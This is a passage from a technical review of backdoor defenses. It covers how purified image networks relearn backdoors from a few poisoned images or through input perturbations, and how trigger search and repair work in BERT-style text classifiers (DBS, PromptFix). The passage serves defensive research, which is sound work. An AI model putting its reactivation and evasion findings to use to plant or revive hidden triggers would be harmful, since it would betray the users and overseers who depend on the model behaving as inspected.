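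### Retraining purified networks on a few poisoned images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained purified networks for five epochs on about 1,000 images. Depending on the attack, one to ten of these images carried the trigger and the target label. A network that relearns the backdoor from so few examples presumably still contains part of it.

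They included two controls. One was a network that had never had a backdoor. The other had gone through exact purification, in which the researchers fine-tune the backdoored network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. No real defender could do this, but it shows what a repair with perfect information can achieve. The table gives the ASR before and after retraining for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, in percent, averaged over three runs:

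| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |

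All five rows would count as good repairs if judged only by ASR before retraining. After retraining, the average ASR is 84% for ANP and 98% for I-BAU, while both controls stay below 9% on every attack. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so checking it would not reveal the problem either.

The backdoor did not always return. With 1% poisoning, ANP's ASR for the blended trigger rose only from 0.29% to 0.82%, less than the clean network's. On ResNet-50, a larger network, I-BAU's ASR for BadNets rose only to 17.94%. A method may therefore erase some backdoors but only block others.

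### Could the retraining have planted a new backdoor?

The clean network's result mostly rules out the possibility that the ASR rose only because retraining planted a new backdoor. The clean network received the same poisoned images and the same training as the purified networks, yet its ASR for BadNets stayed at 0.20%, while theirs reached 100%. Five poisoned images were not enough to teach a clean network the backdoor, so the purified networks must have had some advantage before the retraining.

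This argument works only when the number of poisoned images is very small. Min and colleagues report that using ten BadNets examples instead of five would raise a clean network's ASR significantly. With the blended trigger, a single example raised it from 0.90% to 8.12%.

Repairing a network changes its weights, which might make any new pattern easier to learn, even if the network never had a backdoor. Exact purification doesn't rule this out, because it teaches the network to ignore the same trigger that the retraining uses. One missing control is to apply ANP or I-BAU to a clean network before retraining it, which would show how much of the rise comes from the repair.

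The result also matters in practice because a model's owner may well fine-tune it for a new task, even though an attacker rarely gets to retrain it. If the new data contains a few poisoned images, a purified network could regain a backdoor that a clean network would not have learned from them.

### Reactivation through the input alone

A second reply to the objection comes from tests that change only the input, not the weights. Min and colleagues trained a small generator to add a faint perturbation to each triggered image, so that the purified network would respond like its retrained copy. Across five repair methods and four attacks, this raised the attack success rate by an average of 66.13 percentage points. The perturbations had little effect on images without the trigger or on clean networks.

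The clean networks resist these inputs partly because of how the generator was trained. An earlier version fooled them too, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for misleading an exactly purified network, which served as a stand-in for a clean one. The result still shows that some inputs can reactivate the backdoor without exploiting a weakness that clean networks share.

The attack they call query-based requires the purified network's weights, because its generator learns from a retrained copy of that network. Perturbations developed for one repair method reached an average attack success rate of 32.1% on networks repaired by other methods, which is probably closer to what an attacker without the weights could expect.

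In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) added the same perturbation to every triggered image, changing each pixel value by at most 5% of its range. They searched for this perturbation both with full access to the purified network and by querying the network for its predicted scores. The paper shares an author with FT-SAM and SAU, so the bad results for those two methods don't come from a rival group. The results are percentages averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. FST repairs a network by resetting its final layer and fine-tuning.

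| Network | ASR after repair | ASR, full access | ASR, queries only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The search fooled clean networks (last row) almost as often as repaired ones, so the table doesn't show that all four repairs failed. Using only queries, the search succeeded against the four repaired networks 58.47% of the time on average, less than two points above its rate against the clean network. It fooled the network repaired with SAU less often than the clean one. Much of this "reactivation" must be the weakness to universal perturbations that clean networks also have.

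The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet. With queries only, the ASR was 40.81% for purified networks and 14.02% for clean ones. With full access, it was 71.04% for purified networks and 39.76% for clean ones. These averages cover every repair method in the study, including any that failed to remove the backdoor in the first place, so they may overstate the gap.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also simulated an attacker who doesn't know which repair the defender used. The attacker repairs some copies, develops a perturbation on them, and tries it on networks repaired by other methods. The average ASR ranged from 70.33% against FST to 99.51% against attention distillation. The column for FT-SAM exactly repeats I-BAU's full-access results, which looks like a copying error. The test also lacks a clean network for comparison, an important omission given the high rates in the table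 above.

Adding random noise to every input to disrupt such perturbations didn't help much. The strongest noise tested lowered the FT-SAM network's accuracy to 70.12%, and the ASR was still 74.57%.

### Measuring the backdoor inside the network

Zhu, Liang and Wu tried to measure what remains of a backdoor without activating it. They first identify the neurons in the backdoored network whose output changes most when the trigger is present. They then show triggered images to the backdoored, purified and clean networks and compare how these neurons respond. For each layer $l$, $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between the purified and backdoored networks, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones. Averaging over $N$ layers gives the backdoor existence coefficient:

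$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}.$$

$S_{A,A}^{(l)}$ compares the backdoored network with itself. A purified network scores 1 if it responds like the backdoored network and 0 if it responds like the clean one. For example, if similarity to the backdoored network is 0.7 for the purified network, 0.2 for the clean one and 1 for the backdoored network itself, the score is $(0.7-0.2)/(1-0.2)=0.625$.

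The coefficient stayed high in many networks whose ASR was near zero. It was highest for FST, which changes the final layer most, and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. For most attacks, it correlated strongly with the ASR after reactivation with full access, though each correlation is based on only six repair methods.

However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor survived. The purified network started from the backdoored network's weights, while the clean network was trained separately, so the purified and backdoored networks may respond alike for reasons unrelated to the trigger. An exactly purified network would make a better zero point because it would also have started from the backdoored network's weights.

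### Why the backdoor returns so easily

Min and colleagues explain relearning by how far a repair moves the weights. They mixed the backdoored network's weights $W_0$ with the purified network's weights $W_1$,

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1,$$

and measured the ASR at points between $t=0$ (backdoored) and $t=1$ (purified). With ordinary repairs, the ASR climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed low until they made up over 80%.

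When they moved in a straight line from the weights of an exactly purified network to those of a network repaired by another method, the attack success rate stayed low throughout. They conclude that both networks lie in the same basin, a region of weights where the loss on triggered images is low, but that ordinary repairs stop near its edge. A little retraining can then restore the backdoor. Retraining doesn't follow that straight line, though, so the measurements alone don't prove the explanation.

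Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tests it more directly. PAM first reconstructs likely triggers with an existing method called BTI-DBF and adds them to clean images, with the correct labels. At each training step it moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update $W$:

$$\min_W\ L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}\right).$$

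$L$ is the average loss on the clean images and the images with reconstructed triggers.

Suppose a single weight, $W$, controls the backdoor. $W$ is 10 in the backdoored network, and the backdoor works whenever $W$ is above 6. Ordinary training on triggered images does little to lower $W$ further once it is just below 6, where a small change would revive the backdoor. With $\rho=3$, PAM tests the network at $W+3$, so it keeps lowering $W$ until $W$ reaches 3.

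BTI-DBF alone left ASRs of at most 2.64% on the four attacks in the first experiment, but retraining raised them to between 68.57% and 100%. With PAM, which relies on the same reconstructed triggers, retraining raised them only to between 2.69% and 8.31%. The ASR after retraining was still above 92% when BTI-DBF was combined with sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights in the direction that most increases the loss rather than towards the backdoored network. The direction of the step therefore matters, as the explanation predicts.

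Min and colleagues claim that PAM's average ASR after retraining is below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their table gives 7.48% for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they also chose $\rho$ separately for different attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They suggest raising $\rho$ as far as possible while keeping clean accuracy above a set limit. Against the blended trigger, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the ASR after retraining from 33.29% to 2.69% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

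### BI-BAU: unlearning as a third task

PAM depends on reconstructing a usable trigger. BI-BAU, a June 2026 method from Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind FT-SAM), does not. They treat a purified network as one that learned the clean task, then the backdoor task, then the unlearning task. Networks tend to forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones, and the aim here is to make the network forget the backdoor task but keep the clean one.

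Poisoned training actually teaches the clean and backdoor tasks together. To check whether it is reasonable to treat them separately, Zhu and colleagues trained a network with a BadNets backdoor in both orders, clean task first and backdoor task first, mixing in a few examples of the other task each time. The final accuracy and attack success rate were similar to those of ordinary poisoned training. Zhu and colleagues tested this only for BadNets, whose trigger has little in common with the objects in the images.

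They define unlearning as complete if the purified network gives the same outputs as a clean network on both clean and triggered images. To derive a condition for this, they assume that outputs change in proportion to the weights. Let $\Delta_b$ be the weight change caused by the backdoor task and $\Delta_u$ the one caused by unlearning. Complete unlearning then requires

$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot(\Delta_b+\Delta_u)=0$$

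for every clean and triggered image $x$. If the backdoor task left the outputs on clean images alone, unlearning must leave them alone too, which makes it orthogonal to the clean task. On triggered images, unlearning has to cancel the effect of the backdoor task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that $\Delta_u=-\Delta_b$, so unlearning should run parallel to the backdoor task and in the opposite direction.

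That conclusion is stronger than the equation, which only requires the effects of the two changes on the outputs to cancel. The blocked network at the start of this section meets the definition of complete unlearning, although its $s$ is still 10. Reversing $\Delta_b$ would also return $s$ to 0.1. The condition therefore describes erasure better than the definition it is derived from.

A defender knows neither $\Delta_b$ nor the clean network. Zhu and colleagues translate the condition into a requirement on altered training images, which the backdoored network should assign to the target class and a clean network should assign to their true class. Real triggered images meet this requirement. Because the altered images and the clean network are both unknown, the researchers estimate them in turn with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for problems with hidden quantities.

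The expectation step looks for altered images $\tilde x$, given the current network. In the version that doesn't need to know the target class, it maximises

$$L(f_b(\tilde x),y)-\lambda_1\ell_{kd}+\lambda_2\ell_{prior},$$

where $f_b$ is the original backdoored network and $y$ the correct label. The first term makes the backdoored network wrong. The second keeps the current network's answer close to the correct one, so that the image still shows its original object. The third favours changes that resemble the backdoor in the network's final layer, and a setting $k$ limits how far they may disturb the image's own features.

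The maximisation step trains the current network, with weights $\theta$, by minimising

$$L(f_\theta(x),y)+L(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)+\gamma_1\frac{1}{1+d^\top F_u d}+\gamma_2\,d^\top F_c d,\qquad d=\theta_b-\theta.$$

$\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights. $F_c$ measures how much the outputs on clean images depend on each weight, and $F_u$ does the same for the altered images. The last term discourages changes to weights that strongly affect the outputs on clean images. The second-to-last term shrinks as the weights that strongly affect the outputs on altered images move away from their backdoored values, so it pushes the network away from the backdoored one, as PAM does.

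In practice, the expectation step uses gradient steps to find a single altered version of each image, rather than estimating a probability distribution. This makes the algorithm close to SAU, which alternates between perturbing images and retraining, but with extra terms in both steps.

### BI-BAU before and after reactivation

Zhu and colleagues repeated both of Min and colleagues' tests on their own purified networks. Each cell gives the average ASR, in percent, after the repair, after retraining, and after the query-based attack. The averages cover ten attacks, or nine on GTSRB.

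| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact purification | 0.44 / 10.04 / 1.47 | 0.00 / 4.24 / 0.41 | 0.00 / 0.40 / 0.05 |
| ANP | 17.07 / 51.35 / 44.99 | 34.73 / 82.03 / 50.82 | 10.64 / 63.54 / 38.14 |
| SAU | 10.83 / 77.73 / 45.74 | 20.91 / 85.51 / 59.12 | 9.28 / 45.64 / 16.04 |
| PAM | 12.86 / 45.18 / 30.72 | 14.82 / 64.61 / 37.49 | 0.00 / 31.89 / 0.00 |
| BI-BAU | 3.91 / 12.48 / 5.75 | 4.44 / 31.91 / 7.43 | 1.44 / 4.66 / 3.14 |

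BI-BAU comes much closer to exact purification than ANP or SAU does. It lowers accuracy by about six points on CIFAR-10 and by more than eleven on Tiny ImageNet, where SAU lowers it by eight and ANP by less than three. BI-BAU is weakest against the striped clean-label trigger, whose ASR rose after retraining to 33.77% on CIFAR-10 and 96.72% on Tiny ImageNet. That attack's backdoor features overlap with those of the target class, so unlearning can hardly be parallel to one and orthogonal to the other.

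In an ablation on four attacks, ordinary adversarial training left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retraining. With the two terms that align unlearning with the backdoor, the ASR after retraining was only 6.82%, but accuracy dropped from 85.12% to 80.82%. Adding the two terms that protect the clean task brought accuracy back to 84.16%.

The comparison favours BI-BAU in one respect, because Zhu and colleagues varied its settings by attack, while a defender would have to choose them without knowing the attack. They used a $k$ of 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for a trigger that looks like a reflection, and 0.2 for four other difficult attacks, and they also changed the learning rate.

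Some results also conflict with the earlier study by Min and colleagues. After retraining, PAM's ASR for BadNets rose to 3.90% in that study but to 58.10% in this test. ANP's was 100% in the earlier study and 3.60% here. ANP lowered accuracy by nearly four points in this test and by only 0.3 in the earlier one, so it may have pruned more here and removed more of the backdoor. Whether a repair survives retraining therefore depends on its settings as well as its method.

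The tests cover CLIP, which matches images with captions, and image classifiers, including a vision transformer. They don't include generative language models, where backdoors can also persist through further training.

### What would show that a backdoor is gone

The internal measurements and the retraining results don't agree. Zhu and colleagues also computed the backdoor existence coefficient, rescaled so that a clean network scores about 0.12 and the backdoored one about 0.88. These are averages over the seven CIFAR-10 attacks for which they report it:

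| Repair | Rescaled coefficient | ASR after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| ANP | 0.48 | 44.12% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.35% |
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 9.60% |

By this measure, SAU's networks respond to triggered images like clean ones, yet they relearn the backdoor most easily. The coefficient describes a network's current responses, which a small change to the weights may alter. A low coefficient and a low ASR together are therefore not enough to show that the backdoor is gone.

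Retraining is the more informative test, but using one fixed number of poisoned images makes it crude. Even exact purification failed against the reflection trigger on CIFAR-10, where the ASR returned to 70.80%. Either fine-tuning on real triggers left part of the backdoor in place, or two poisoned images were enough to teach the network this trigger from scratch. Results for a clean network would have helped to tell which, but the tables don't include them.

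A better experiment would vary the number of poisoned images and compare how many a purified network and a clean network put through the same repair each need to reach an ASR of, say, 50%. Researchers could also teach the purified network a new trigger of the same kind, such as a patch with a different pattern in another corner. If the network learned the old trigger no faster than the new one, retraining would have revealed no trace of the backdoor. For input perturbations, researchers should report how much more often the perturbations work on the purified network than on the repaired clean network, with the same limit on perturbation size.

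If a model fails any of these comparisons, part of the backdoor remains. Passing them all would be good evidence that the backdoor is gone, but not proof, because a different kind of retraining or perturbation might still bring it back.

Defenders can choose a repair's settings by planting their own backdoor in a copy of the model and repairing that copy. They could then retrain the repaired copy on a few of their own poisoned images. This would show, at least for the planted backdoor, whether those settings erase it or only block it.

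## Searching for triggers in text classifiers

I-BAU searches for a trigger by slightly changing pixel values, and the result is still an image. A text classifier reads tokens, the words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "dull" and "cf", so a defender repairing a text model needs a different way to search for triggers.

### Why I-BAU's inner step doesn't carry over

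A text model first looks up each token's embedding in a table. A defender can use gradients to find how to change an embedding so that the loss rises, but not which token to use instead, because the table lookup isn't differentiable. If the defender adds a small vector to the embedding anyway, the result will almost never match another token's embedding, so it will rarely correspond to a sentence.

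The rest of the model still accepts such vectors. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) reports that one small change in embedding space, the same for every token, can mislead a text classifier, and gives a way to turn the change back into text. This attack is the closest analogue of I-BAU's inner step, but it doesn't repair the model. It also shifts every token slightly, whereas a word trigger such as "cf" has a large effect from a single position and leaves the other words unchanged.

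An inserted trigger also changes the length of the input. A one-token trigger turns a sentence of six tokens into one of seven and moves every later token along by one place. SAU relies on the difference $g(x)-x$, which is undefined for sequences of different lengths. The trigger's position can matter too. Some backdoors in TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, work only when the trigger is in the first half of a text or, in question answering, in the question.

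Syntax and style triggers are even harder to find because they have no fixed token. The Hidden Killer attack rewrites a sentence to open with a subordinate clause, and the words differ each time.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, concluded that removal methods for images, including *Neural Cleanse*, fine-pruning, attention distillation and ANP, "cannot be easily adapted to the NLP domain" (natural language processing). The reason they gave is that text inputs are sparse, discrete and sequential. That reason fits *Neural Cleanse* well, since that method searches for an input, but it barely applies to ANP or fine-pruning, which never alter the input. Shen and colleagues didn't test any of the listed methods on text.

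### DBS: mixing tokens instead of choosing one

Their own method, dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), looks for ten tokens that make the model assign clean texts to a chosen class. Trying every combination is impossible, because BERT, a common language model, has 30,522 tokens. DBS instead gives each token $c_j$ a score $w_{ij}$ at each trigger position $i$ and mixes all the embeddings together:

$$\tilde e_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_k\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}.$$

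The second formula is a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Replacing a choice with a mixture in this way is called relaxation. The loss now changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient steps can improve them.

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how evenly the mixture is spread. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, whose scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, the weights would be:

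| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1.5 | Score 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At temperature 1, the mixture is far from any real token. The model was never trained on such vectors, so it may respond to them arbitrarily. Shen and colleagues found mixtures with a very low loss even in clean models, so finding one isn't evidence of a backdoor.

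At a temperature of 0.1, the mixture is almost exactly the first token. But a search that started at this temperature would easily get stuck. If the third token were the real trigger, its weight of 0.00005 would have almost no effect on the loss, so the gradient would barely raise its score.

DBS therefore starts warm and cools down as it goes:

1. Take gradient steps in the scores for a set number of epochs.
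2. If the loss is below a chosen bound, halve the temperature.
3. If it isn't, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the scores.
4. Repeat, and keep the best result that consists of real tokens and has a loss below the bound.

For example, a search might lower the temperature from 2 to 1, 0.5 and then 0.25. If the loss was then too high, it would raise the temperature to 1.25, alter the scores and search again from there.

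This backtracking works because the real trigger must have a very small loss, since the attacker trained the model to respond strongly to it. If the search settles on real tokens with a large loss, it has not found the trigger. Most optimisation problems offer no such way to tell whether a low point is the lowest one.

Cooling and backtracking both helped DBS tell backdoored models from clean ones. Shen and colleagues tested it on 20 of each for three tasks. Without cooling, DBS flagged many clean models as backdoored, and its accuracy was only 60% to 62.5%. Without backtracking, it missed 20% to 30% of the backdoored models, compared with 5% to 15% for the full method.

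In sentiment analysis, where the model labels reviews as positive or negative, DBS could also mistake an ordinary word for a trigger. The word "terrible" may turn many reviews negative even in a model with no backdoor, and I-BAU may find similar natural weaknesses in an image network. DBS avoids such words by using a second, clean model to check that the recovered tokens are neutral. The defender therefore needs a trustworthy model for the same kind of task, which is a much stronger requirement than a clean dataset.

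### Retraining against the recovered tokens

DBS repairs a model the same way as *Neural Cleanse*, by running one search per class and then retraining. Unlike I-BAU, it doesn't search the retrained model again for another weakness.

Shen and colleagues repaired 60 backdoored TrojAI models, 20 each for sentiment analysis, recognising names in a text, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. The clean set was 10% of the training data. They added the recovered trigger to a fifth of these texts and kept the correct labels.

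| Task | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9% → 89.2% | 98.0% → 5.1% |
| Name recognition | 97.8% → 95.9% | 95.7% → 3.2% |
| Question answering | 72.7% → 72.0% | 99.8% → 9.1% |

The average ASR fell below 10% in every task, with little loss of accuracy. However, the test has no control in which the same models are fine-tuned without a trigger, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the search. The triggers were characters, words and short phrases, all of which DBS can represent.

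Using correct labels matters because the formula in the paper's main text instead describes raising the loss for the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) explain how this can go wrong in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. Suppose a news classifier sees a sports story with a trigger and assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "business" (the target), 0.06 to "world", 0.03 to "sports" and 0.01 to "science". Raising the loss for "business" lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. The logit for "world" therefore rises twice as fast as the one for "sports", and the model may answer "world".

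The ASR would then be zero, but the trigger would still determine the answer. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting. They recommend measuring accuracy on triggered texts and comparing it with a clean model's accuracy. Training on the correct label avoids the problem in this example because it directly raises the logit for "sports".

### PromptFix: a second set of tokens to cancel the trigger

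*PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) again combines the search and the repair in one minimax problem, but leaves every weight of the model unchanged. The defender instead puts a few soft tokens in front of every input. These are vectors that the model processes as if they were the embeddings of real words. In a transformer, the hidden state of each token depends on the other tokens, so a well-chosen prefix can change how the model responds to a trigger.

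PromptFix optimises two sets of soft tokens. The set $r$ imitates the trigger, and the fixing prompt $p$ counters it. If $c$ is the suspected target class and $\oplus$ joins sequences together, the objective, averaged over the clean texts, is

$$\min_p\Big[w_p L(f(p\oplus x),y)+w_\phi\|\phi(x)-\phi(p\oplus x)\|^2-\min_r L(f(p\oplus r\oplus x),c)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean texts. The second keeps the prompt from changing $\phi$ much, where $\phi$ is the hidden state that the model passes to its final classifier. The last term makes the imitated trigger as effective as possible at producing class $c$, and the minus sign makes the prompt counteract it.

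The method alternates between 100 steps on $r$ and 100 steps on $p$, for 25 rounds. In practice, as in the DBS experiments, the steps on $p$ lower the loss for the correct label instead of raising the loss for the target.

Implementing the method exactly as printed could cause two problems. The paper's complete formula has a plus sign before the last term, which would make the prompt help the trigger. The printed algorithm also resets the tokens of both the imitated trigger and the prompt at the start of every round. Resetting the imitated trigger makes sense, but resetting the prompt would discard the repair so far.

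Like DBS, PromptFix builds its imitated trigger from mixtures of vocabulary embeddings, but it never forces them to become real tokens. Zhang and colleagues think finding the exact trigger is difficult and unnecessary. In one model they show, the real trigger was the word "tale", but DBS returned ten unrelated tokens, including "necklace", "spin" and "securities".

They also argue that soft tokens make it unnecessary to try different trigger positions. A transformer adds a position vector to each embedding, so a freely chosen $r$ could include the effect of being at another position. But $r$ is restricted to mixtures of vocabulary embeddings, so it may not be able to reproduce the effect of every position.

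### How PromptFix compares with AWM

Jinghui Chen worked on both PromptFix and *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, and the two methods have much in common. Both alternate between finding a trigger and countering it, and both are meant for very small clean sets. They differ in what they change:

| | AWM | PromptFix |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated trigger | One pattern added to every image | Soft tokens placed before every text |
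| Aim of the search | Any wrong answer | One suspected target class |
| What the repair adjusts | A mask for each weight | A fixing prompt |
| Numbers to learn | About 11 million in ResNet-18 | 7,680 for ten tokens in DistilBERT |
| Original weights afterwards | Reduced | Unchanged |

To choose the target class, PromptFix runs the procedure for each candidate and compares how high and how stable the imitated trigger's attack success rate is during the repair. This is manageable with two classes but takes a lot of compute with hundreds.

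PromptFix leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a publisher can easily distribute the repair as a patch of ten prompt vectors. But the backdoor stays in the weights and returns when anyone runs the model without the prompt. In the terms of the reactivation tests, PromptFix blocks the backdoor rather than erasing it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether further training would weaken the block.

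### Two or four examples

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues repaired 100 TrojAI sentiment models based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They gave the defender two or four training examples, adapted DBS to the small samples, and removed its clean reference model, which a defender in this setting wouldn't have. PromptFix\* is a version that uses some unlabelled text and stops training against the trigger once the loss is low enough. Each cell gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent; before repair, these were 88.4 and 91.06.

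| Method | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| DBS | 64.08 / 12.33 | 71.22 / 10.60 |
| PromptFix | 75.92 / 15.93 | 75.19 / 10.56 |
| PromptFix\* | 73.38 / 12.88 | 75.20 / 10.00 |

PromptFix keeps more of the accuracy, especially with two examples, while the ASRs are similar. The paper states that PromptFix\* beats DBS on both measures, but the printed two-example figures don't show this. Those figures may contain errors, because PromptFix's overall ASR of 15.93% is lower than its ASR for character triggers (18.07%) and for word and phrase triggers (16.36%), and an average can't be lower than both of its parts.

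Even the better repairs lost about 13 points of accuracy in a task where guessing gives 50%. These accuracies also make the low ASRs less impressive. With four examples, PromptFix misclassified about 25% of clean reviews but sent only 10.56% of triggered ones to the target class. If both classes are equally common and the ASR counts only reviews from outside the target class, a model that ignored the trigger would have to misclassify about 39% of the target class to average 25% error. The repair may therefore have biased the model against the target class, or left it with a trigger that pushes reviews away from that class. Measuring accuracy on triggered reviews from both classes would distinguish between these explanations.

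More data helped remove the backdoor but didn't restore accuracy. On ten of the models, increasing the number of examples per class from two to 20 lowered the ASR from 17.50% to 6.82%, while accuracy stayed near 82%.

The defender's examples may also come from a different source than the training data. When Zhang and colleagues used IMDB film reviews to repair models trained on Amazon product reviews, PromptFix was more accurate than DBS with two or four examples. With eight, DBS was slightly more accurate (79.63% against 77.86%), but PromptFix had the lower ASR (4.86% against 8.37%).

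The number of soft tokens makes a large difference. In ten models whose real triggers had at least six tokens, imitating the trigger with a single token left an ASR of 69.96% with four examples, while using ten tokens lowered it to 14.25%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's length should therefore allow for a long one. A longer fixing prompt also removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy. One prompt token left accuracy at 87.34% and ASR at 56.19%, while ten left them at 75.27% and 14.25%.

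### Direct tests of the image methods

None of this shows how I-BAU, ANP or AWM would do on a text classifier. A short literature search found no such test, although one may exist. Zhang and colleagues discuss all three methods but compare PromptFix only with DBS and with a filter that removes suspicious words from the input. Chapagain and colleagues don't use any of the three as a baseline either.

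The nearest evidence comes from machine translation. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tests several repairs on an English–German translation model with 10% poisoned data. The triggers are inserted tokens such as "cf" and "bb", or substituted synonyms, and they make the model produce an unrelated output. The results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100. A repair should lower the score on triggered sentences and preserve it on clean ones.

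| Repair | Triggered sentences | Clean sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.2 | 27.0 |
| Attention distillation | 15.1 | 25.7 |
| I-BAU | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| AWM | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| FT-SAM | 6.1 | 26.2 |
| The paper's own method | 3.0 | 26.6 |

I-BAU and AWM removed most of the backdoor behaviour and hardly affected ordinary translation, so the 2022 judgement that such methods don't adapt easily was perhaps too pessimistic. But FT-SAM did slightly better on triggered sentences without searching for a trigger. Much of the improvement may have come from retraining, since the defender had a large clean set, equal to 10% of the data, and the comparison leaves out plain fine-tuning. The results also don't include ANP.

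### Triggers that a mixture of tokens can't represent

Relaxation deals with the obstacle that stopped I-BAU's search at the embedding table. It gives the defender gradients, and it lets the search insert something into a text instead of adding a vector to what is already there. It works less well when the backdoor responds to more than an inserted token. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT models that classify film reviews. Each cell gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

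| Attack | Before | DBS | PromptFix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EP: changes only the trigger's embedding | 90.61 / 100 | 73.04 / 12.61 | 90.44 / 12.94 |
| NeuBA: works across many tasks | 92.04 / 60.77 | 81.88 / 27.08 | 91.43 / 10.31 |
| LWP: spreads the backdoor over many layers | 91.32 / 99.78 | 78.20 / 45.18 | 90.17 / 21.60 |
| TrojanLM: hides the trigger in natural sentences | 90.99 / 87.72 | 87.67 / 53.07 | 85.61 / 34.87 |
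| Hidden Killer: uses sentence structure | 90.50 / 90.79 | 81.27 / 62.50 | 89.13 / 55.92 |

Both methods worked best on EP, whose backdoor is only in the embeddings of particular tokens, and worst on Hidden Killer. Another table in the paper lists PromptFix's ASR against Hidden Killer as 62.52%, which would make it no better than DBS.

Shen and colleagues had nevertheless used DBS to detect Hidden Killer with 95% accuracy. This may be because detection requires only that some string of tokens flips a backdoored model more easily than a clean one. For removal, the string must activate the backdoor in much the same way as the real trigger, or training against it will leave the model's response to sentence structure in place.

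Part of the remaining ASR may not come from the backdoor, because rewriting a sentence can also obscure its meaning. Chapagain and colleagues retrained a BERT model on clean film reviews only, and it correctly classified 74.83% of reviews rewritten in the Hidden Killer style, compared with 91.20% of reviews with an inserted word trigger. On a dataset of hateful posts, a model repaired with their own method still labelled 47.55% of posts from outside the target class as the target, yet its accuracy on rewritten posts was within 0.12 points of the clean model's. Zhang and colleagues don't report the ASR of a clean model, so it isn't clear how much of their 56% ASR is ordinary error.

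Chapagain and colleagues propose repairing the model by training it to give the same output and a similar hidden state with and without the trigger. For Hidden Killer, they first recover the sentence template from suspected poisoned examples, which a defender with only the model and a clean set does not have. Even with these examples, the repair failed on one seven-billion-parameter model, Mistral, which classified 46.80% of rewritten news stories correctly, compared with 78.50% for a clean version.

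An attacker can also design a word trigger that is hard to find by gradual search. The SOS attack uses several words that must all appear together, and it trains the model to behave normally when only some of them do, so a search can find half of the trigger without any indication that it is close. PromptFix left SOS with an ASR of 72.13%, and DBS detected it less reliably than the other attacks. SOS is also fragile because it needs the complete trigger. When Zhang and colleagues masked ten words at a time in five copies of each text and took a vote over the model's predictions, the ASR fell to 31.16%.

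Relaxation also doesn't remove the need for a target class. Both DBS and PromptFix measure success by how reliably the soft tokens produce one label. A backdoored chatbot may write insecure code or answer a harmful request in many different ways, and Zhang and colleagues say that PromptFix can't be applied directly to such models. BEEAR, a later method for generative models, perturbs hidden states instead of searching for trigger tokens.

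## Pruning backdoors out of language models

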